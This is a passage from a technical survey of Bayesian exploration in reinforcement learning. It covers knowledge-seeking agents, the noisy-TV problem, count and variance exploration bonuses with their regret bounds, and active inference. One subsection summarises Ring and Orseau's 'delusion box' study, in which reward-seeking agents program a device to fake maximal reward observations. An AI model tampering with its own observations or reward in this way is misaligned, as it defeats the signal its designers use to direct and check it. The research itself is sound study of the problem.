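The proof depends on a limit to how much the agent can learn. Gains add up over time. The expected total over any number of steps is the entropy of the prior minus the expected entropy of the final beliefs, and entropy cannot be negative. Whatever policy the agent follows, its expected total gain is therefore at most the entropy of its prior:

E[IG₁ + IG₂ + IG₃ + …] ≤ Ent(w)

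For example, an agent that considers eight environments equally likely has a prior entropy of 3 bits, so it expects to gain at most 3 bits in its whole life. It therefore expects at most 300 steps with an expected gain above 0.01 bits. The real environment may produce more such steps on average. But the agent's mixture of the eight environments gives every history at least 1/8 of the probability that the real environment gives it, so the real average is at most 8 × 300 = 2,400.

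The agent evaluates whole plans as well as single steps. Under geometric discounting, each gain contributes to the value of the plans made at all earlier steps, with weights that add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). The expected sum of the plan values is therefore also finite, so the value of the agent's best plan approaches zero with probability 1.

This is where it matters that the agent chooses the most informative plan available. If even the best plan is worth almost nothing, so is every other plan. The value of a plan is a weighted sum of divergences, one for each environment, and none of them is negative. One term belongs to the true environment:

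w(μ | h) · KL(μ ‖ ξ)

With probability 1, the weight of the true environment doesn't shrink to zero, so the divergence must converge to zero. The mixture's predictions then approach the truth for every plan, including plans the agent will never carry out.

A related but narrower guarantee holds for a passive observer, which predicts a sequence it cannot influence. Its expected total error, measured as KL divergence, is at most log (1/w(μ)). Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, proved tight bounds that hold with high probability as well as on average. These results concern only the sequence the observer sees. Similarly, an ordinary agent's predictions become accurate along the path it follows. KL-KSA's predictions also become accurate on other paths, because it would follow any path it could still learn from.

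The bound is useless if the prior has infinite entropy. This happens with the coin of unknown bias, because the agent spreads its belief over a continuous range of biases. The gain from each flip shrinks, but the total grows without limit, by about 3.3 bits for every hundredfold increase in the number of flips. AIXI's standard prior also has infinite entropy, because for any computable prior, it gives each environment at least a fixed share of the weight that prior gives, and some computable priors have infinite entropy. Designers can keep the total gain finite by discounting future gains or by choosing slightly different weights that keep the entropy finite. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses such weights.

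Total surprise has no comparable limit in a world with chance events, since a fair coin keeps adding 1 bit per flip forever. In a deterministic world, the true environment μ gives the agent's actual history a probability of 1, so the mixture gives it at least w(μ), the starting weight of μ. The total Shannon surprise therefore can't exceed log(1/w(μ)), which is 3 bits if the starting weight is 1/8. The early agents succeed in deterministic environments because the total surprise they can receive is finite.

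Even KL-KSA may never learn for certain which environment it is in. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No evidence gathered before Tuesday can refute it, and after Tuesday a version with a later date takes its place. The theorem guarantees only that the agent's predictions become accurate, without saying how long this will take.

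### The noisy tile

*AIXIjs* tested the three agents in a simulated maze on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. An agent can step in four directions or stay still, and it senses only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile, the dispenser, gives a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is on it. The agents looked six steps ahead, used 600 simulated futures to choose each action, and discounted with γ = 0.99. Each agent had 50 runs of 200 steps in the same maze.

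In the noise experiment, a tile next to the starting position produced random percepts. It drew them uniformly from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agent could expect to find by exploring. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stopped exploring and stayed to watch the tile. KL-KSA explored the maze normally because the random percepts did not change its beliefs.

The design makes this a demonstration that surprise-seeking can fail, and it offers no evidence about how often that happens, since the experimenter built the tile as a trap. More telling results come from the ordinary maze, which has no such tile. There the agents used one of two sets of beliefs. In one, the agent knew the layout and was unsure only which of the 100 tiles held the dispenser. In the other, it knew neither the layout nor the number of dispensers, and its beliefs about each tile were independent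 of its beliefs about the rest. The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles that the agents had visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Agent | Layout known | Tiles independent |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

When the agent knew the layout, it had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. The dispenser was then the only unpredictable thing left, with about 0.81 bits of expected surprise per step, and the surprise-seeking agents stayed on it. KL-KSA had no more information to gain, and because it breaks ties at random, it wandered and came across a few more tiles, which partly explains its lead in that column. The spread between runs is also wide, because some agents found the dispenser almost at once and others only after a long search.

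With independent beliefs, an agent could still learn something from every unvisited tile, and KL-KSA had visited more than 90% of the maze after 100 steps. The agents now differed clearly, and the gap between Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA probably comes from the planner. After an agent has visited an empty tile 98 times without a reward, it assigns a probability of at most 1/100 to a reward on the next visit. Such a reward would give at least 6.6 bits of surprise. It adds only about 0.07 bits to the expected surprise, but a planner that samples a few hundred futures and has to guess the largest possible reward can easily misjudge this contribution. *AIXIjs* describes the agent as prone to "chasing vanishing probabilities".

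In the maze with a known layout, both surprise-seeking agents collected more task reward than the reward-seeking Bayes-optimal agent. It helped them that the only source of noise was also the only source of reward. According to *AIXIjs*, the Bayes-optimal agent should still have done at least as well. The paper considered a planning problem or a programming error but found neither, so the result remained unexplained. The result was similar when the reward-seeking agent was given 2,000 simulated futures per step. However, Bayes-optimality guarantees the highest reward only on average over all possible dispenser locations. The experiment used just one location, and the agent looked only six steps ahead.

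Information gain also takes more computation, because the agent has to update and measure its whole set of beliefs at every simulated step. Its planning time therefore grows with the square of the number of candidate environments, while the other agents' planning time grows only in proportion to that number. KL-KSA's utility function also gives no weight to task reward itself. In a run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, the agent found the dispenser early, left it, and had explored over 90% of the maze by step 440.

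### The noisy TV

Deep learning researchers call the same failure the "noisy TV" problem, after an agent that cannot stop watching a screen full of static. It became a standard objection to prediction-error bonuses. In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by adding a television to a simulated maze and letting the agent switch it to a random channel. Agents with a prediction-error bonus learned the task much more slowly than they did without the television.

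Ignoring everything the agent cannot influence doesn't help here, since the agent itself changes the channel. An information-gain reward deals with the problem in principle, provided that the agent's candidate environments include one in which the channels are random. Otherwise the agent may keep revising its beliefs in search of a pattern. KL-KSA avoids this under the assumption that the true environment is among its candidates, which may not hold for a neural network with limited capacity.

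### Traps and faked observations

Orseau and colleagues also showed that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It does this without a special rule, because a trap in which nothing new can happen cuts off all future learning, and the value function already includes that loss.

Suppose a patient agent can learn 3 bits in the part of the world it knows how to reach. There is also a door that leads to a trap with probability 1/2, and opening it would reveal whether it does, giving the agent 1 bit. If the agent opens the door immediately, it expects 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 bits. If it first explores everything else, it expects 3 + 1 = 4 bits, so it leaves the door until last. But then it opens the door, because a trap can no longer stop it from learning anything else. The agent avoids the door only while it has enough left to learn elsewhere, and only if it suspects a trap in the first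 place.

An agent might also interfere with its own senses. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the rest of its environment that can replace any observation with another. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program that determines what it will see. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box to cheat:

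- A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it could earn an average of 0.5 honestly, it does this at the latest when it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- A goal-seeking agent, which receives its reward once its observations match a goal, has the box show it those observations if that is quicker than reaching the goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which earns a reward for each correct prediction, makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
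- A knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box consistently.

The last agent's reward is minus the prior probability of its whole history, so it tries to make that history as improbable as possible by ruling out environments. Suppose environments that contain a delusion box have a combined prior weight of 0.3, and the true environment has a weight of 0.0001. While the agent watches only the output of its own program, every environment with a box remains possible, and the probability of the history cannot fall below 0.3. The agent can lower that probability towards 0.0001 by observing the real world.

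In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that, unlike rewards, "knowledge cannot be faked". An agent that writes its own observations knows in advance what they will be, so it learns nothing from them.

Ring and Orseau argue informally for their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent, giving a "statement" with supporting reasons. The statement concerns an agent that already knows its environment, and they only expect the learning agent to behave similarly. Their argument also uses a surprise reward and assumes that environments and box programs are deterministic. If the box could draw on real randomness, a surprise-seeking agent could use it to keep generating reward, as it would with a noisy television. An agent rewarded for information gain would have no reason to do so once it understood the device. Ring and Orseau also expected the knowledge-seeking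 agent to go on gathering knowledge in environments that can rewrite its code, though more timidly.

### Computability

Like AIXI, KL-KSA over all computable environments is not a practical program. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that, for finite planning horizons, both surprise-seeking and information-seeking agents have limit-computable policies whose value is within any fixed ε of the best. Limit-computable means that a program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, although nobody can tell when they have.

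Leike and Hutter proved only a weaker result for exactly optimal policies. A machine could compute one if it had access to answers that even limit-computation can't provide. The difficulty is that when two actions have equal or nearly equal values, a program that keeps improving its estimates might switch between them forever. An agent that accepts a small error can choose either. They left open whether a better result is possible, but expected that it is not.

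They also found that surprise-seeking can fail even without noisy percepts if the agent's probabilities do not add up to 1. This happens with AIXI's mixture because some of its environments may stop responding, and the probability of that event is not assigned to any percept.

In their example, an agent looks one step ahead and considers two equally likely environments. Action α produces a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other, so it would reveal which one is real, but in both cases the environment responds with a probability of only 0.1. Action β produces a 0 in both environments, with probability 0.5, and reveals nothing. Under the mixture, α gives each of its two percepts a probability of 0.05, and β gives its single percept 0.5. The entropy formula then yields

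- for α: 2 × 0.05 × log (1/0.05) ≈ 0.432 bits
- for β: 0.5 × log (1/0.5) = 0.5 bits

The agent chooses β and learns nothing, because it counts the chance of silence as uncertainty about what it will see. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this. The two results of α then have a probability of 0.5 each, so α is worth 1 bit. The only result of β is certain, so β is worth 0 bits, and the agent chooses α. The rescaled mixture predicts at least as well as the original and is still limit-computable.

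## Adding an exploration bonus to the reward

A knowledge-seeking agent ignores the task, and a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring too soon. One compromise is to maximise the expected total of r + λ · i, where r is the task reward, i is the exploration bonus and λ is the bonus's weight. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats maximising this sum as a way to solve a constrained problem, in which the agent earns as much task reward as it can while collecting at least a set amount of the bonus. A higher λ corresponds to a larger required amount.

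The same sum can produce very different behaviour, depending on whether the agent's plans allow for what it will learn along the way.

### Planning with frozen beliefs

An agent that plans in the Bayes-adaptive MDP updates its belief from b to b′ inside the plan, so the plan allows for the bonus shrinking as the agent learns. This is impractical for all but the smallest problems, so most bonus methods keep the belief fixed at b while they plan:

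V_b(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + λ · i(s, a, b) + γ · Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, b, a) · V_b(s′)]

The agent still updates its beliefs after every real step and then plans again. While planning, it treats its current average transition probabilities as the true ones. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, call this simplified problem the mean MDP. It has only as many states as the physical world, so standard methods can solve it quickly.

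Without a bonus, an agent that plans in the mean MDP gives information no value. In the two-lever example, it values two pulls of the uncertain lever at 1.00 and two pulls of the sure lever at 1.04, so it never explores. The Bayes-optimal agent values starting with the uncertain lever at 1.10. If we add a bonus of 0.06 per pull of the uncertain lever, the agent that plans in the mean MDP makes the same first choice as the Bayes-optimal agent, whatever the sure lever pays. But the right bonus depends on how many pulls remain. It is zero on the last pull and would be more than 0.06 if more than two remained.

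If the plan accounts for changes in the agent's beliefs, the value function already includes the value of information, and the bonus adds extra reward for learning. The value function leaves out the value of information when the plan treats beliefs as fixed, so the bonus serves as a substitute.

Deep learning systems mostly use a version of the second approach. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) notes that information gain and similar bonuses depend on the data collected so far, so they change as the agent learns. Researchers often treat them as ordinary rewards anyway, and the paper says this simplification works very well in practice.

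### Kolter and Ng's bonus

The best-known guarantee for frozen planning comes from Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*. Their agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but not the transition probabilities. It plans H steps ahead without discounting and adds the bonus

λ / (1 + n(s, a))

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, plus a number of imaginary observations that express the strength of its prior. This bonus method did poorly in the maze test of Guez and colleagues.

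Kolter and Ng proved that with λ = 2H², the agent's value is within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but a limited number of steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, that number is at most of order

(S · A · H⁶ / ε²) · log(S · A / δ)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The theorem does not say when the bad steps occur. It also assumes that the agent stops updating its beliefs about a state and action once n exceeds 4H³/ε.

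The proof starts from the fact that if the agent has n counts for a state and action, one more observation changes its predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. A plan has at most H observations, and each affects future rewards worth at most H. Roughly, then, learning can add at most 2H²/(1 + n) to the plan's value, which equals the bonus. With the bonus included, the frozen plan's value is therefore always at least as high as the best Bayesian plan's.

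Optimism is harmless once it is small. After 4H³/ε counts, the bonus is at most ε/(2H) per step, or ε/2 over a whole plan. Call such a state and action "known". At any moment, one of two things is true:

- The agent has a chance of at most ε/(2H²) of meeting an unknown state and action within H steps. Its plan is then almost accurate, and its value is within ε of the Bayes-optimal value.
- The chance is higher. The agent may then do badly, but it often gathers a new count, and only S · A · 4H³/ε counts are needed before everything is known.

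In the second case, the agent needs up to about 2H²/ε attempts for each new count, and each attempt lasts H steps. Multiplying these figures gives 8 · S · A · H⁶/ε², which explains the sixth power.

The guarantee is very loose. Kolter and Ng tested the agent on a chain of five states with two actions, where each action has the opposite of its intended effect with probability 0.2. For H = 6 and ε = 0.6, the formula gives about 1.3 million steps even before including the logarithm and the constants, while the experiment lasted 5,000 steps. The theorem requires λ = 72, but the best value they found was 2.5. They also found that a strong but wrong prior hurt performance, because it shrank the bonus while supplying a poor model of the world.

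Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian optimistic Kullback–Leibler exploration*, reduced H⁶ to H⁴, although their bound treats the smallest non-zero transition probability in the environment as a constant. Their agent, BOKLE, has no explicit bonus. It plans with the most favourable transition probabilities within a small KL divergence C of its average beliefs, where C shrinks in proportion to 1/n². After many observations, this is almost the same as adding

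√(2C · Var[V])

where Var[V] is the variance of the value of the next state. The implied bonus falls in proportion to 1/n, as Kolter and Ng's does, but it is zero if every possible next state is equally valuable. BOKLE thus avoids some of the exploration that could not have helped.

### Counting the same novelty repeatedly

Freezing beliefs has a side effect on the bonus itself. Suppose that H = 10, so λ = 200, and that the agent has one prior count for an action it has never taken. The first bonus is 200/(1 + 1) = 100. A frozen plan that takes this action ten times in a row in the same state expects to receive the full bonus each time, for a total of 10 × 100 = 1,000. In reality, the count rises with each use, and the agent would receive

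200 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) ≈ 404

The plan overstates the bonus by a factor of about 2.5. The task itself could pay at most 10 over the same ten steps.

This also distorts the comparison between plans. Taking ten different new actions once each would earn 1,000, but under the frozen plan, repeating one of them ten times appears to earn just as much. Replanning after each step limits this distortion, because once the agent has taken a new action, that action's bonus drops to 67 and an untried action with a bonus of 100 looks better.

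The proof still holds if the bonus is capped at H per step, because no plan can earn more than H in task reward, so a bonus of that size is enough to keep the plan optimistic. This cap removes most of the excess. With the cap at 10, the frozen plan includes 100 in bonuses, and the agent would receive all 100, because even the tenth uncapped bonus, 18, is above the cap. The largest remaining discrepancy is at 19 counts, where the plan includes 100 in bonuses and the agent would receive about 83.

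### When a bonus shrinks too fast

Kolter and Ng's guarantee is relative to the Bayes-optimal agent, which may never find the best policy. Their second theorem shows that an agent using the bonus can fail in the same way. For any bonus that is at most λ/nᵖ for some p greater than 1/2, there is an environment in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent is worse than the true optimum by a fixed amount on infinitely many steps.

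The environment has two levers. The first pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The second always pays slightly less than 3/4, and the agent knows this. After n pulls of the first lever, its average payment typically differs from 3/4 by about 0.43/√n. If the bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n, it eventually becomes too small to make up for an ordinary shortfall in that average. The agent then switches to the second lever, where it learns nothing new, so it never returns to the first.

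For λ = 1 and p = 1, this can happen within 22 pulls, with a loss of about 0.045 per step forever after. Unlike Orseau's proof, the failure does not depend on strange priors or a changing environment. The loss is small, and Kolter and Ng considered the setting fairly extreme.

A bonus of λ/√n avoids the problem to a specified accuracy and with a specified probability. An earlier algorithm, MBIE-EB, uses this bonus and has a guarantee relative to the true optimum. It explores much more than an algorithm with a bonus proportional to 1/(1 + n) because its bonus shrinks more slowly. After 100 tries, 1/√n is 0.1, while 1/(1 + n) is 0.0099. According to Lee and colleagues, the difference arises because an agent seeking the best policy for the real environment has to learn facts it doesn't have. The Bayes-optimal policy is hard to compute, but the agent already has all the information that defines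 it.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the saving disappears when algorithms are judged by the total reward they lose, averaged over the prior, because the Bayesian algorithms with known guarantees of that kind explore as much as their non-Bayesian counterparts.

### A bonus based on the spread of beliefs

Count bonuses treat every state and action as a separate mystery. Often they are related: an agent that has found out how one door works may know how all of them do. The bonus proposed by Sorg and colleagues takes such knowledge from the prior. It is

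λ_R · σ_R(s, a) + λ_P · √(Σ over s′ of σ_P(s′ | s, a)²)

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about the expected reward, and σ_P is the standard deviation of its beliefs about each transition probability. This is uncertainty about the rules and not about the next outcome, so a coin known to be fair earns no bonus. The uncertain lever pays with probability 0.8 or 0.2, each with weight 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.3. After one payment, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and it falls to 0.24.

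If the agent knows that the environment is deterministic, it learns everything about an action from a single try, and the bonus for that action drops to zero. A count bonus would continue to reward the action. If the agent's beliefs about different actions are linked, one try can also remove the bonus for actions it has never taken.

Sorg and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent comes close to the best policy for the real environment on all but a polynomial number of steps. The theorem assumes the environment is drawn from the agent's prior and experience with one action never increases the number of samples needed for another. For a prior with independent beliefs about each action, the bonus falls in proportion to 1/√n, and the method is nearly the same as MBIE-EB. This agrees with Kolter and Ng's second theorem, since a guarantee relative to the true optimum requires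 the slower rate.

The coefficients in the proof are even less practical than Kolter and Ng's. They come from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, so its bounds are loose. For a problem with five states, two actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives λ_P ≈ 6,000, even though no policy could earn more than 20 in discounted task reward.

### Continuous worlds

Counting fails in robotics, where the state is a list of continuous measurements and never repeats exactly. In SOMBRL, an algorithm from Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, the agent learns a model that gives both a mean prediction μₙ of the next state and a standard deviation σₙ for that prediction. The standard deviation covers only what the agent doesn't know about the dynamics, and excludes random noise. Before episode n, the agent chooses the policy that maximises the expected total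 of

r + λₙ · ‖σₙ‖

The agent plans as if the mean prediction were correct, so this is also planning with frozen beliefs. With λₙ = 0, the agent only exploits its current model, and as λₙ grows without limit, it becomes a pure explorer.

The main theorem bounds the regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy, over N episodes of fixed length. With high probability, it is at most of order

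Γ_N^(3/2) · √N

where Γ_N is the largest amount of information that N episodes of data could give about the dynamics. If Γ_N grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode approaches zero. The proof has two parts. First, if λₙ is large enough, the planned value is never below the true value of any policy. An episode can then lose much reward only if the agent passes through places where its model is uncertain. Second, each such visit reduces the uncertainty, and Γ_N limits the total that remains to be found.

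The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The dynamics and the policies are continuous, the rewards are bounded, and the noise is Gaussian with a known variance.
- The unknown dynamics belong to a class of functions whose smoothness is set in advance by a kernel, a rule for how strongly the outcomes of similar actions in similar states resemble each other. A known limit applies to how complicated they are.
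- The model is a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of unknown functions for which μₙ and σₙ have exact formulas.

The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends heavily on the kernel. For very smooth dynamics, Γ_N grows only as a power of log N, and the regret bound grows little faster than √N. The common Matérn kernels also allow rougher functions, with smoothness set by a parameter ν. For these kernels, Γ_N grows roughly as N to the power d/(2ν + d), where d is the number of inputs, and the regret bound grows more slowly than N only if ν is greater than d. One of the tests used a simulated humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 controls, which makes d equal to 88, so ν would have to be above 88.

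In such tests, Sukhija and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks and let an automatic procedure choose λₙ, so the evidence there is experimental. One test used a real radio-controlled car that received little reward until it had parked. Without the bonus, the learning system succeeded in one attempt out of five and settled on not moving in the others. With the bonus, the same system learned to park in 20 trials. In simulation, the two versions did about equally well on tasks with frequent rewards, and most of the image-based control tasks showed no clear difference either.

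### Mixing instead of adding

An agent that has little experience of an action is unsure of its reward as well as its consequences. An additive bonus leaves the unreliable reward estimate in the sum at full strength. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, argue that even small errors of this kind can spread through the value function and cause needless exploration. Their algorithm uses a weighted average:

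(1 − u) · R + u · E

Here R is the estimated reward, E is λ times the agent's uncertainty about rewards and transitions, and u is E divided by its largest possible value. When the agent is very uncertain, E has the most influence on its choices. As the agent learns, R becomes the main influence.

Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 and are equally uncertain, and that the largest possible E is 1:

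| Uncertainty E | Scores if added | Scores if mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 and 1.1 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.82 and 0.10 |

With addition, the first action leads by 0.8 at every level of uncertainty, even if its estimate is based on luck, whereas with mixing it has no lead until the agent has learned something. But mixing also makes the agent ignore correct early signs of a high reward, which a Bayes-optimal agent would use.

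For finite MDPs with bounded rewards, Ma and Lee proved that the regret after T steps is at most of order

√(S · A · T) / (1 − γ)^1.5 + S² · A / (1 − γ)²

up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on the first term by more than such factors, and it dominates once T is at least S³ · A / (1 − γ). For five states, two actions and γ = 0.95, that is 5,000 steps. The number of steps on which the agent falls short by more than ε has a similar, nearly optimal bound.

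The Bayesian version requires the agent's uncertainty to fall in proportion to 1/√n and its prior to be mild enough for data to override it. Common priors for transitions and rewards qualify. Ma and Lee show how the method fails without such a prior. In a problem with two levers and λ = 1, an agent that starts out confidently wrong has so little uncertainty that it can keep choosing the worse lever forever.

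Their experiments on small problems suggest that having a bonus matters more than its exact form. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 steps in two standard tests, a five-state chain and a deterministic world of two loops:

| Method | Chain | Two loops |
|---|---|---|
| Mean MDP, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| Kolter and Ng's bonus | 3,430 | 386 |
| Variance bonus | 3,465 | – |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

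On the chain, the standard error for EUBRL is 16, so its lead over the variance bonus could be due to chance. Ma and Lee tuned each method's settings to each task, which also makes small differences hard to interpret. EUBRL had a clearer advantage in larger problems with rare rewards.

### Why a fixed coefficient runs out

If λ is fixed, the total bonus an agent can expect for information gain is limited, even with unlimited computation and beliefs that change inside the plan. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) note in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that expected information gain is the expected reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The limit on a knowledge-seeking agent's total gain therefore applies here too, so after any history h, the agent can expect at most λ · Ent(w(· | h)) in bonuses for the rest of its life.

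Suppose each exploratory action costs at least c in expected task reward, after subtracting whatever the information is worth for the task. The agent takes such an action only if the bonus covers the cost, which requires an expected gain of at least c/λ. Starting from the prior, it therefore expects to do this at most

λ · Ent(w) / c

times. With a prior entropy of 3 bits, λ = 1 and c = 0.05, the limit is 60. Doubling λ only doubles it. No published theorem appears to state this limit directly, but it follows from familiar facts. Cohen and colleagues use the same finite supply of information to explain why their agents explore less and less.

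Orseau's theorem also still holds with such a bonus if the prior has finite entropy and the discounting is geometric. If the agent entered the unrewarding corridor in his proof infinitely often, the information it could still expect to gain from its plans would shrink to zero, along with the task reward. The rest of the proof then works as before.

The delayed-payoff example, in which a risky action may start to pay at some unknown step, shows how quickly the bonus can become inadequate. After a failed trial at step k, a payoff is still to come with probability 1/(k + 3). Every environment on the agent's list is deterministic, so the expected information from another trial equals the entropy of its result. For k = 100, this is at most

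(1/103) · log₂ 103 + (102/103) · log₂ (103/102) ≈ 0.079 bits

The trial lowers expected task reward by at least 0.447, in units of undivided reward (the 0.045 found earlier is the same loss multiplied by 1 − γ = 0.1). The bonus can cover this only if λ is above 0.447/0.079 ≈ 5.7. Planning several trials doesn't help, because each one has to cover its own loss. Later failures raise the requirement:

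| Last failure at step | Most information from another trial (bits) | Smallest expected loss | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.077 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.079 | 0.447 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.495 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 0.0015 | 0.499 | 339 |

These are the most favourable cases, because they assume that the agent waits long enough for any payoff to have begun. At step 101, a trial would yield only 0.0014 bits. With λ = 6, the agent would wait until about step 1,700 before trying again. If that trial failed, the agent would never try again, because the next trial would require a λ of about 70. The bonus therefore adds one trial, and the agent would not discover a payoff that begins at step 5,000.

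*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents the fading of the bonus as an advantage, because the bonus then stops distorting the agent's goal. It proves that, as data accumulate and the agent's beliefs settle on the truth, information gain approaches zero and the value function returns to that of the original task. For a function with d inputs and smoothness α, the proven rate is n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of data points. With α = 2, halving the bound takes 8 times as much data for two inputs and 128 times as much for ten. But the proof assumes that the agent's data are enough to identify the truth, and an agent that has stopped exploring may never collect such data.

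Raising λ over time would keep the agent exploring. SOMBRL's guarantee requires λₙ to grow in proportion to √Γ_N, and Γ_N can increase without bound in a continuous world. In the delayed-payoff example, a λ proportional to the step number would be enough, since the λ needed grows slightly more slowly than that. However, Cohen and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the methods that use such growing bonuses beyond finite MDPs and similar settings.

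A rising coefficient can also give the agent a lasting reason to learn trivial things. Suppose that at each step the agent can either take the safe reward of 0.5 or flip a coin of unknown bias. After n flips of a roughly fair coin, the next flip is expected to provide about 0.72/n bits of information. If λ equals the number of steps so far and the agent has flipped the coin at every step, the bonus stays at about 0.72 per flip. This is more than the safe reward, so the agent has a reason to flip the coin forever, although it learns less from each flip than from the one before.

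## Exploration terms derived from free energy and empowerment

Designers who add a bonus have to choose what to reward and how much. Some researchers think this choice is unnecessary because curiosity follows from a deeper principle. The best-known proposal is active inference, a theory from neuroscience developed by Karl Friston and others. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) claims that the theory removes the need for "ad-hoc exploration bonuses". Another proposal starts from empowerment, the influence an agent's actions can have on its later observations.

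### Free energy

According to the free energy principle, living things persist by keeping their observations unsurprising. An agent cannot easily calculate the surprise of an observation o, −ln p(o), because many hidden states x of the world could have produced it. It therefore keeps an approximate belief Q(x) about the hidden state and minimises the variational free energy:

F = E[ln Q(x) − ln p(o, x)] = KL(Q(x) ‖ p(x | o)) − ln p(o)

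where E is the average over Q. The divergence is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. It equals the surprise when Q is the exact Bayesian posterior.

In the lever example, the uncertain lever pays with probability 0.5, so the surprise of a payment is 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the agent keeps its belief that the environment is rich at 0.5, F is 0.916. If it raises the belief to the correct 0.8, F falls to 0.693. So far, the theory is a standard method of approximate inference.

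To plan, the agent also needs goals. Active inference expresses them as a distribution p̃(o) that gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. The agent then prefers policies with a low expected free energy:

G(π) = E[ln Q(x | π) − ln p̃(o, x)]

Here Q(x | π) is the agent's prediction of the hidden state before it sees o, and the average covers the states and observations it expects under π. The usual next step is to write p̃(o, x) as p̃(o) · Q(x | o), which combines the wanted observations with the agent's ordinary inferences from them. Substituting this gives

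G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

The first term is low if the agent expects to see what it wants. The second is the negative of the expected information gain, so minimising G favours learning. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) keeps this split and adds a reward for information about which model of the world is right.

The split has no visible bonus coefficient, but p̃ contains one. To turn a reward r into preferences, a designer can make p̃(o) proportional to exp(r/λ). Minimising G is then the same as maximising

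E[r] + λ · E[IG]

The designer still has to choose λ by deciding how sharply p̃ favours high rewards. With λ = 1, an agent that looks one step ahead values the information from the uncertain lever at 0.193, and pulls it whenever the sure lever's reward is below 0.693. The Bayes-optimal agent with two pulls chooses the uncertain lever first only when the sure reward is below 0.56. If the sure reward is 0.65, the one-step agent's first choice lowers its expected reward over the two pulls by 0.135.

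### Which step brings in the information term

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, asked whether G is really the free energy of the future, as its name suggests. Variational free energy compares the model with the agent's beliefs after an observation. If one keeps that comparison and averages over future observations, the result is

E[ln Q(x | o) − ln p̃(o, x)]

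G uses the prior, Q(x | π), where this formula uses the posterior, Q(x | o). The two formulas differ by E[ln Q(x | o) − ln Q(x | π)], which is the expected information gain. The information term therefore comes from replacing the posterior with the prior, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that it is there "by construction".

They also argue that the natural extension of free energy discourages exploration. That depends on how one writes the preferences, because they use a different factorisation for each formula. The table applies both factorisations to both formulas:

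| Model of preferences p̃(o, x) | Free energy of the future | Expected free energy G |
|---|---|---|
| p̃(o) · Q(x given o) | −E[ln p̃(o)] | −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[IG] |
| p̃(o given x) · Q(x given π) | −E[ln p̃(o given x)] + E[IG] | −E[ln p̃(o given x)] |

The free energy of the future neither rewards nor penalises information under the first factorisation, and penalises it under the second. The main criticism, that it does not reward information, therefore holds in both cases.

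Millidge and colleagues accept rewarding information. They propose minimising the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it wants, which also produces an information term. But this objective adds a reward for noisy observations. With the first factorisation, the information and noise rewards sum to the entropy of the predicted observation, which is its expected surprise. An agent with this objective is therefore drawn to noise, as Shannon-KSA is.

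### Replies to the criticism

The main defence derives G from physics. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) considers whole paths through time. For a path of actions a and a path x of the outside world, Bayes' rule gives

−ln P(a) = E[ln P(x | a) − ln P(x) − ln P(a | x)]

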